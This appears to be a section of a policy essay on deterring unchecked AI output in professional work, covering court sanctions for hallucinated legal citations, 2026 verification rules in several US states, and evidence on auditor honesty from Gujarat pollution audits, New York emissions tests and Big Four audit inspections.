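The smallest penalties cost a lawyer a few hours' earnings. A Los Angeles judge ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99 over several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A $1,000 sanction would have triggered a mandatory notice to the State Bar of California, which suggests that the judge thought a report to the bar would hurt much more than the money. In a class action covered in Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer offered to give up the fees. The judge instead ordered a $250 payment, referred the lawyer to the court's conduct committee and struck the motion to approve the settlement, which delayed the settlement for the class members.

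Paying the other side's costs is usually more expensive, as with the $39,000 award in what appears to be *Flycatcher*. But a penalty deters less if the lawyer can avoid paying it, and Law360 reports that the judge in that case noted the lawyer had given the opposing lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

A judge can also remove the lawyer from the case. In February 2026, Judge Julie Robinson in Kansas fined Sandeep Seth $5,000, revoked his admission to the court and ordered him to report himself to his licensing authorities, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

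Dismissing a case as a sanction hurts the client first. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims after repeated violations of its rules, imposed a $15,500 penalty, and ordered the lead lawyer to pay more than $80,000 of the defendants' fees. A client who loses a case this way can sue for malpractice but, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* explains, has to prove that the lawyer's breach caused a loss. A client with a weak case might have lost anyway, so the lawyer may owe little in malpractice damages.

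A referral for discipline can end a lawyer's career, but only if the disciplinary body acts. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama referred a lawyer whose brief contained two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations. The court also struck parts of the brief and awarded the other side its fees for the sanctions dispute, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). When asked where the citations came from, the lawyer said only that they "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions".

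The judges in that case complained about the lawyer's lack of candour, which seems to strongly affect the size of a penalty. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Choe-Groves imposed no sanction on a lawyer who disclosed his own AI errors. A judge in Maine ordered a training course and clear firm procedures instead of a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

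Leniency towards lawyers who find their own errors makes sense, because they had to check the brief to find them, even if they did so late. Leniency towards lawyers who apologise after an opponent catches their errors is harder to defend. It gets errors corrected quickly, but it also reduces the penalty for skipping the check.

### Which of the signers has to check

The lawyer who writes a brief often isn't the one who files it. An out-of-state lawyer usually works with local counsel, who is admitted to practise in that court and also signs the brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules with a brief that contained invented authorities. Two had to pay $3,000 each. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute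 and paid nothing, despite taking responsibility for the errors.

Other judges have been less forgiving. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock punished four lawyers from both sides of a case, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* (2026). According to *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*, one of the four, who was local counsel, did not know that the lead lawyer had used AI but admitted not checking the cases. In the dismissed case that UIC Law Library describes, local counsel had to pay 15% of the defendants' fees for part of the case, or more than $14,000.

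Judge Mark Kearney in Philadelphia took a middle course. A senior New York lawyer had asked local counsel to sign and file a brief that neither had checked. When fake cases were discovered in it, she fired the junior lawyer who had used AI. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) criticised her for not explaining why she hadn't read the cases herself. She had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Local counsel had to send the decision and his AI policy to a group of local lawyers, to remind them that local counsel have their own duties under Rule 11, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026).

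The Delaware approach seems fair to the lawyer in that case, but it gives local counsel a reason to prefer receiving briefs late. Making every signer check everything duplicates work. If looking up a brief's citations costs $200, three signers spend $600, and the second and third can find only what the first missed. It would probably be better to make one named lawyer responsible for the lookup and penalise the others only if they had reason to doubt it. If no one is named, each signer may assume that another has done the lookup.

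Penalties can also fall on someone other than the people who decide how much time a firm spends on checking. The Delaware Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at the large firm Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The case is apparently *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), where the firm had an AI policy and had trained its staff, so the court may have had good reason not to penalise it. But if a firm cut its review time to match a rival's fees, fining one employee would leave the cut as profitable as before.

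### The 2026 rules in Florida, Texas and California

In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended Rule 2.515, which covers everyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including people without a lawyer. The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar change in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). California has two separate measures, a set of ethics rules in the State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a bill, SB 574.

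| | What the signer or lawyer must do | Must filings disclose AI use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Represent that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | No, and local courts may not demand it | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Texas Rule 13 | Verify the filing, including that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | No | Proposed, with an expected start of October 1, 2026 |
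| California ethics rule 3.3 | Verify that authorities exist and are not misstated or out of context | No | Proposed; comments closed August 6, 2026 |
| California SB 574 | Have a responsible lawyer personally read and verify each citation | Yes | Passed by legislators on August 31, 2026 |

Demir still listed the Texas rule and the California ethics rule as proposals in the second half of October. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to act on SB 574, according to Captain Compliance's *California Passes SB 574*. A California bill becomes law unless the governor vetoes it in time. However, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) still called it a bill on October 8, so lawyers should confirm its status before relying on it. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's supreme court on AI is also considering a verification rule, according to *PA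 courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026).

People who sign filings in Florida certify that there are "good grounds" for them only to the best of their knowledge, but the new clause on authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who relied on a database that was wrong, as Westlaw and Lexis briefly were about the fake opinion in *Mata*, would seem to breach that clause, although the judge could decline to impose a penalty.

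A proposed Texas rule would require anyone who signs a filing to promise that they checked it. The state's existing rule covers groundless filings only if the lawyer acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot could avoid penalties. The proposed rule would cover that lawyer too. It would also require judges to presume good faith and, before striking a filing, either try lighter penalties or explain why those wouldn't be enough.

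A late amendment to California's SB 574 changed who must read the citations in a filing from "the attorney" responsible for it to "an attorney" responsible for it, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). That seems to allow several signers to share one lawyer's check. California Courts Newsroom's *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026) reports that the bill also requires "reasonable steps" to verify all AI-generated material.

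### Disclosing AI use or confirming that cases exist

According to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, SB 574 is the only one of the four to require disclosure to the court. Some federal courts also ask for disclosure. The Northern District of Texas, for example, requires a notice on the first page of any brief written with generative AI.

Disclosure can show a busy judge which briefs to check, but it becomes less useful as AI use spreads. Suppose that only AI-assisted briefs contain invented citations and that every lawyer discloses honestly. If 18% of briefs use AI, the judge can find all the invented citations by checking only those briefs, but if 90% use it, the judge has to check nearly every brief.

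Lawyers won't always disclose AI use, either. Local counsel in the Mississippi case didn't know that AI had been used for the brief. A lawyer who does know may worry that disclosure will attract scrutiny or put off clients, and it is hard to prove that someone used AI. Disclosure can therefore put honest lawyers at a disadvantage against rivals who keep quiet.

A duty to confirm that each authority exists avoids these problems. It applies whether the error came from a chatbot, a colleague or a client, and anyone can check compliance by looking up the case. Florida's judges called the local disclosure orders "reasonable", but replaced them because they had become a patchwork of obligations.

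The weakness of a confirmation rule is that lawyers who file invented citations have usually just signed a Rule 11 certificate, and breaking one more promise has no consequences for them until someone catches them. A specific promise may still remind lawyers who trust the tool too much that they need to check its output. It will do less for those who know the risk and skip the lookup to save time. A court could make the promise harder to give falsely by asking for a working link to every authority, which takes little extra effort for a lawyer who has looked them all up.

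Confirming that a case exists doesn't show that it supports the argument. The California ethics rule covers cases that lawyers misstate or take out of context. The Texas rule covers fabricated holdings but not disputes about how to interpret a real case. A lawyer who misdescribes a case can often present the error as an interpretation.

### How many skipped checks a fine outweighs

The next table compares some of these penalties with what a lawyer saves by not checking. It uses the earlier figures for a brief with 20 citations, where looking up the cases costs $200 and reading them costs $1,500.

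| Penalty | Briefs without a lookup that would save as much | Briefs without a reading that would save as much |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | About 1 | Less than 1 |
| $999.99 | 5 | Less than 1 |
| $3,000 | 15 | 2 |
| $39,000 | 195 | 26 |

A lawyer who expects a $3,000 fine less than once in 15 briefs would save money by not looking up the citations. With the 2024 version of GPT-4o, a lawyer who skips the lookup would get caught about once in six briefs if somebody catches 80% of invented citations, so the fine is large enough to make checking worthwhile. If somebody catches only 10%, the lawyer would get caught about once in 46 briefs, and the fine is too small. With Claude Fable 5.2, the lawyer would get caught only about once in 310 briefs even if somebody catches 80%, so a $39,000 penalty would also be too small.

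Typical fines are much too small to justify the cost of reading the cases. Reading them would save a lawyer money only if he expected a $3,000 fine in every second brief without it. So far, the penalties have mostly been for citing authorities and quotations that don't exist.

These comparisons leave out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may well cost more than the fine. Kearney used publicity as part of the penalty, and the $999.99 fine suggests how much lawyers fear a report to the bar. But there seems to be no good estimate of how many clients a sanctioned lawyer loses. Researchers could make one from public court records by counting lawyers' new cases before and after a sanction and comparing the change with that for similar lawyers who weren't sanctioned.

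Evidence is also lacking on whether sanctions raise lawyers' insurance premiums. Malpractice policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, so lawyers usually pay those themselves, but the policies may cover a client's claim over a lost case. If a sanction raised the premium by $1,000 a year for five years, the $5,000 total would be more than the fines in Delaware. Insurers could check their renewal records to see whether premiums rise after a sanction.

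### Why a rising case count doesn't show that penalties fail

Some judges think light penalties have failed. The two lawyers in *Mata* and their firm had to pay $5,000 in 2023. Some lawyers have since paid far more, and the number of cases involving unchecked AI output has kept rising. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from the case, reasoning that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases to cite.

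The number of recorded cases would climb even if penalties worked, as long as AI use grew fast enough. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, Charlotin's database would gain about 475 US cases involving lawyers in a year, 34 times as many as in 2024. If the database now picks up twice as large a share of the errors, filings with errors have increased 17-fold. The error rate per brief has then risen by 70% if lawyers write ten times as many briefs with AI as in 2024, but fallen by 15% if they write 20 times as many. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The fall in quarterly cases during 2026 doesn't show that penalties work either, since better models and late recording could explain it.

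A penalty doesn't always stop a lawyer from offending again. Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned the same lawyer twice and threatened to refer him to the state's disciplinary board after a third offence. Lawyers who start checking after a fine, however, never appear in the database again.

Comparing lawyers who got heavy penalties with those who got light ones would be misleading, because judges punish the worst offenders hardest. But federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could compare lawyers who happened to face strict judges with those who faced lenient ones. Detecting a fall in repeat offences from 10% to 5% would take about 435 lawyers in each group. There were only 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, which is too few to run this test yet.

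It would also miss the effect on lawyers who have never received a penalty but read about those who have. Florida would be a better test because its rule started on a known date. Researchers could draw random samples of briefs from before and after June 15, 2026, look up every citation, and do the same in a neighbouring state that didn't change its rules. Looking up every citation would find the errors that nobody caught at the time, so better detection couldn't distort the result. As with the brokers' files, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 briefs from each period in Florida alone, and more with the comparison state.

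The researchers should analyse two groups of Florida courts separately. Several judicial circuits already required lawyers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, and had to drop those rules when the statewide one began. The other courts had no specific AI rule until the statewide one required confirmation. If errors then fell in these courts, requiring confirmation probably helps. If errors rose in the circuits that dropped their own rules, the old disclosure and certification orders probably prevented some errors that the new rule doesn't.

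## Auditing and inspection: what happens when the client chooses the checker

Unlike lawyers in court, auditors have no opponent with a reason to find their errors. The audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, while the investors and lenders who rely on the opinion have little say. Private inspectors who measure factories' pollution or test cars' exhausts often work under the same arrangement, and economists have studied how it affects their honesty.

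The conflict is sharper than in mortgage broking. A borrower usually wants a quick answer and doesn't mind whether the broker checks, but a factory that pollutes too much wants the inspector to miss it. Careful firms can then lose clients even if checking is free. In the two-broker game, each file earned $300 and a broker who alone skipped checks won 70 of 100 files. If those figures stay the same but checks cost nothing and clients prefer whoever doesn't look closely, both firms keep checking only if 50 × $300 ≥ 70 × ($300 − x), so the expected penalty x still has to be at least $86 a file. Cheaper checks, including checks by AI, therefore solve less of the problem in auditing and inspection than in mortgage broking.

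### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on this conflict, a two-year study with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

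The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and an audit firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and do so again when the three years were up. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

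The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None announced | 20% of readings, on unannounced visits |
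| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Near the end of the second year they also visited some ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what plants actually emitted under both arrangements.

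Auditors' reports on ordinary plants were often false. For particles in chimney gases, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant. The drop therefore wasn't due to more honest auditors joining the scheme.

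Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but this result is less robust. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily be due to chance. Several ordinary plants had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator acted on audit results, which was to punish mainly extreme violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received closure warnings or had their electricity cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above it. Honest reports therefore put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment, and those plants made most of the reductions.

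The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 a plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about how much harm the pollution does.

The experiment tested the whole reform against the old system, so it can't separate the effects of the individual parts. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor, which removed competition for clients. But the fee also nearly doubled, plants no longer paid it, and auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Duflo and colleagues plausibly argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and still make up the readings.

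There is a little evidence on the separate effect of the bonus for accuracy, because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus was too small to explain honest reporting by itself. Inventing the readings saved an auditor about 26,000 rupees, and the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees, so auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme.

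A Gujarat auditor who invented a reading knew it might be false, whereas an auditor who signs off an AI summary without opening the contracts may honestly believe it. Re-checks can catch both failures, but random assignment and independent pay should work better against invented readings, because an auditor who trusts a tool too much will do so whoever pays the fee.

### Exhaust tests in New York

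New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to return to a garage the next year if it had failed their car. A garage that fails a car therefore risks losing the owner's repairs and servicing, which can bring in over $2,000 a year per car, far more than the test. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less.

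The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) and asked whether garages with more rivals passed more cars. They compared garages in the same broad postal area and allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage. The next table gives the results.

| Tests compared | Change in the pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
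|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Newer garages | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Garages that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

Only 7% of cars fail, so an increase of 0.09 percentage points with each extra rival amounts to one more pass for about every 80 cars that fail. The first rival goes with an increase about three times this average, and the pass rate keeps rising up to about the sixth rival.

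Garages with rivals might pass more cars because they cheat more or because they work harder at honest repairs. The comparison by model year is the best evidence for cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but doing so resets some of the car's internal monitors. Cars from before 2001 could pass with two monitors not yet ready again, and newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to cheat with. Competition raised the pass rate only for the older cars. However, older cars differ in other ways too, and their owners may be more willing to change garages over a failed test. Comparing only cars from 2000 and 2001 would reduce these differences.

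Bennett and colleagues also use the fleet garages as a test. These garages belong to organisations such as police departments and universities and have no outside customers to lose, so nearby rivals shouldn't affect their pass rates. As expected, their pass rates didn't rise with the number of rivals. However, they fell, and by much more than the other garages' rates rose. Fleet vehicles in crowded areas may wear out faster. Still, the result shows that something besides competition varies with the number of garages nearby, which makes the size of the main effect less certain.

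The claim that new garages lead a "race to the bottom" also needs qualifying, because the researchers estimated that new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals within two blocks. The average garage had fewer than two rivals that close. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's.

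The New York study comes much closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of competition. Neighbouring garages had the same test, price and regulator, and differed mainly in how many rivals they had. But nobody assigned rivals at random, and the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates without re-testing any cars. The Gujarat experiment's random assignment and re-checks leave little doubt that the reform caused auditors to report more honestly, but the reform changed several things at once.

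Both studies fit the theory that competition does the most damage where prices can't adjust or buyers want a lenient result, but neither tests the claim about prices. In New York, no garage could set its own price, and garages just inside and just outside the $27 zone responded to rivals in about the same way.

Rivalry also seems to explain only part of the cheating. Multiplying the effect of one rival by the average number nearby gives about 10,000 extra passes a year, or 2% of the number of cars that failed. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because a garage with no rival within two blocks may still have one half a mile away. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*,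 found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. That is good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show whether rivalry caused it.

### Whether competition makes company auditors less careful

The market for listed companies' audits is very different from the market for car exhaust tests. Four firms audit most large companies. Fees are negotiable, and in the US a committee of the board hires the auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't formally make the choice. An honest company may also want a strict auditor to reassure investors, whereas a car owner has no such reason to want a strict test.

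Having only a few big audit firms might help, because Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose. But they add that recent US history shows this isn't enough without a regulator. Credit ratings are similar, because companies pay agencies for ratings that investors rely on. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third big agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The gap was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

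Studies disagree on whether competition between auditors makes audits worse. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, found that companies in US cities with more competition between auditors were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, used a different measure and found that companies more often seemed to use accounting choices to reach their profit targets where a few audit firms dominated the local market. This suggests that competition does no harm and may even help. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) compared 42 countries in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* and found that accounts were generally better where the Big Four had a larger share of the market, but worse where one or two of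 the four dominated the others.

These findings may not conflict. A market with four strong competing firms could produce better audits than one with a single dominant firm or dozens of weak ones. But all three studies measured audit quality by corrections to accounts or statistical signs of manipulated profits, without observing how carefully auditors worked. Both measures also depend on the companies being audited. For example, cities with many auditors probably have more young, fast-growing companies, whose accounts are harder to get right.

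The evidence on fees is a little more direct. In *Fee Pressure and Audit Quality*, Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014) compared what US companies paid their auditors with what similar companies would normally pay. In 2008, during the financial crisis, companies that paid unusually little were more likely to have misstatements in their accounts. Auditors who earned less may have done less work. But companies in trouble bargain harder and have more reason to make their accounts look better, so the low fees may not have caused the misstatements.

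Forcing companies to change auditors might weaken the tie between them. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of this before the 2002 reforms, but Congress didn't adopt it. US rules instead require the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years, but let the firm stay. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied these partner changes using the US audit regulator's data in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. They found no evidence that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

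Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotating auditors has limited effect. Plants there had to change audit firms every three years, but auditors still reported false readings because the plants also chose the next firm. Assigning auditors to companies at random would remove that choice, but a new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assignments of more than a year for financial audits.

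### KPMG's own audit fee

Clients have started to use AI as an argument for lower fees. One of the first known examples is KPMG, one of the Big Four. KPMG International, which coordinates the network's national firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find a new auditor if the fee didn't fall significantly, according to *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (The Irish Times, 2026, republished from the Financial Times).

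Public accounts confirm that KPMG International paid $357,000 for its 2025 audit, down 14% from $416,000 the year before. It would have paid in pounds, so the change in dollars partly reflects the exchange rate. The details of the negotiations come from unnamed people familiar with them, and neither firm would discuss them. AI was only one of KPMG's arguments for a lower fee. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton had audited them for long enough to work faster.

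The story shows a client using AI and the threat of a rival to get a lower price, which is the first step in the argument that competition weakens checking. It doesn't show whether Grant Thornton then checked less, because nobody has published how many hours it worked or what it checked.

A lower fee may still leave enough time for checks. Suppose the 2024 fee paid for 2,000 hours at $208 each. At the same rate, the 2025 fee pays for 284 fewer hours. If AI saves 400 hours of reading documents and its output takes 50 hours to check, the auditor can accept the lower fee, check everything and have 66 hours to spare. If checking takes 200 hours, the auditor is 84 hours short and has to earn less, find savings elsewhere or skip some of the checks. To find out what happened, a regulator would need to know how many hours the auditor spent reviewing AI output, and to re-check some of that output.

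One negotiation is also weak evidence about the whole market. A survey by the data company Ideagen Audit Analytics, cited by The Irish Times, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries it covered. Grant Thornton says its fees reflect the cost of both people and technology, and KPMG points out that AI systems cost money to build and run. If most clients are still paying more each year, falling fees can't yet be a general reason for auditors to skip checks.

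### What audit firms know about their AI tools

To cut review time safely, a firm has to know how often its tools are wrong. The UK's six largest audit firms knew little about this in 2024, judging by the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025). All six tested their automated tools before letting audit teams use them, but none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality once they were in use. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one reported usage against targets.

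Such a target rewards staff for using the tool but not for checking its output. The firms did typically retest a tool when somebody changed it, and one required a new test at least every three years. But a tool can also become less reliable when the documents change, for instance if a client starts using a new form of contract, and then there may be no update to prompt a new test.

Only two of the six firms listed a tool's limitations on the form they used to approve it. Others said they explained them in training or guidance. For example, an auditor who doesn't know that a tool can't read scanned appendices will not think to open them.

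The FRC collected its evidence between April and autumn 2024, when firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, and not to gather audit evidence. The firms were still working out how to adapt their approval processes to AI, and wanted to develop better monitoring. The findings are therefore a useful baseline but a poor description of practice at the end of 2026. The FRC also published guidance on documentation alongside the review, and expects auditors to record their use of AI tools in the audit file. Inspectors should at least be able to use those records to see which parts of an audit to re-check.

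In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves. The FRC calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. It warns that a tool's output may be wrong, that auditors may misuse correct output, and that a firm's methods may rely on a tool for something auditing standards don't allow.

In the FRC's example of misuse, a tool looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises them. An auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the entire contracts and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Comparing the tool's summary with the lease clauses wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the summary is accurate. To avoid the mistake, the auditor has to understand what the tool was asked to do.

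The guidance doesn't require a fixed amount of human review. Firms may review less if a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, and should consider reviewing more if auditors write their own instructions for it. Firms may accept a tool that makes more mistakes than the method it replaces, provided the audit as a whole becomes more reliable.

A tool that reads every contract can find more errors than an auditor who reads a sample. Suppose a company has booked 20 of its 1,000 contracts wrongly. An auditor who reads a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them. A tool that reads all 1,000 and recognises 70% of the wrong ones will flag about 14. However, if all 20 contain the same unusual clause and the tool misreads it, the tool will flag none of them, so the auditor should still read a few contracts that the tool marked as normal.

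Letting firms review less when a tool is reliable also makes economic sense. But each firm judges its own tools, and a firm whose clients want lower fees will be tempted to judge them generously. Tests before a tool's release can't fully establish that it is reliable, because the test documents may not resemble the next client's. If the firms still don't measure how their tools perform on real audits, they have a weak basis for reviewing less. They would have a stronger basis if they published their re-check results, or at least showed them to the regulator.

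ICAS, a professional body for accountants, says in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the guidance was not a response to faults inspectors had found in audits. It is therefore not evidence that auditors have been careless with AI.

The web versions of both FRC documents carry a warning that an AI tool converted them from PDF and that no human verified the result. Skipping this check is probably sensible, because readers know what went unchecked and can compare the web version with the original. An investor reading an audit opinion cannot tell what went unchecked or compare the opinion with the evidence behind it.

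### Why US inspection results improved

The US regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors choose some of each large firm's audits every year and look for serious deficiencies, usually a lack of evidence for the opinion. The Big Four did very well in the latest results, which cover inspections carried out in 2025.

The PCAOB (2026) reported serious deficiencies in three of 64 audits at Deloitte. In separate reports, it found eight in 64 at KPMG and six at PwC. Ernst & Young improved most, from 18 of 64 a year earlier to three of 64 (Accounting Today, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Its three faulty audits had problems in areas such as revenue, income taxes and insurance reserves. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant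 improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the chance of random variation causing a fall this large at 1 in 14,000. That leaves better audits, different inspection methods or a more lenient regulator. But a calculation like this assumes that the inspected audits are comparable from year to year, and they may not be. Inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risk areas, so the results may not be representative of a firm's work, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. If inspectors chose easier audits in 2025, the rate would fall even if auditors were no more careful and inspectors no more lenient.

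The regulator's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. The regulator brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Ellis (2026) calls the regulator "defanged" and reports that it has lost part of its budget.

Some of the evidence, however, points to better audits. The Big Four's rate had already fallen by six percentage points in the 2024 inspections, before the change of leadership, and the PCAOB credited its own efforts to push firms to improve. Inspectors also still found faults in 66% of the audits of securities brokerages that they inspected in 2025, compared with more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).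 That rate would probably have fallen further if inspectors had become much more lenient with everyone, though they could still have gone easier on the largest firms.

The regulator could find out by giving a second team a random mix of audit files from both years, without showing it the first team's findings. If the second team found an equally large improvement, the audits probably got better. If it found many faults in the 2025 files that the first team had missed, the inspections got worse.

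The figures provide very little evidence about whether AI improved or worsened audits. Inspections in 2025 mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts, when firms had only begun to use generative AI, and the deficiency rate doesn't separate audits that relied on AI tools from those that didn't. The rate also can't show the effect of competition, because the same four firms dominated the market in both years and nothing suggests that rivalry between them suddenly eased. To study AI's effect, inspectors would have to record which tools each audit used and compare similar audits with and without them.

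### The Deloitte report in Australia

The best-known AI error by a Big Four firm was in a consultancy report, not an audit of accounts. Deloitte wrote the report about the computer system that penalises Australian jobseekers who miss their obligations. Australia's employment department published it in 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The title called it an "assurance review", but no investor was relying on an audit opinion.

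Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that didn't exist. Rudge then found other invented references and alerted the media. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosing that it had used a generative AI tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, as the Associated Press reported in October 2025. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

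The case shows that a large firm with a reputation to protect can deliver work with unchecked references, and that a client can accept and publish it without noticing. It isn't evidence that competition was to blame, because nothing public shows that Deloitte cut its review time to win the contract or match a rival's price. Trusting the tool too much would explain the errors just as well.

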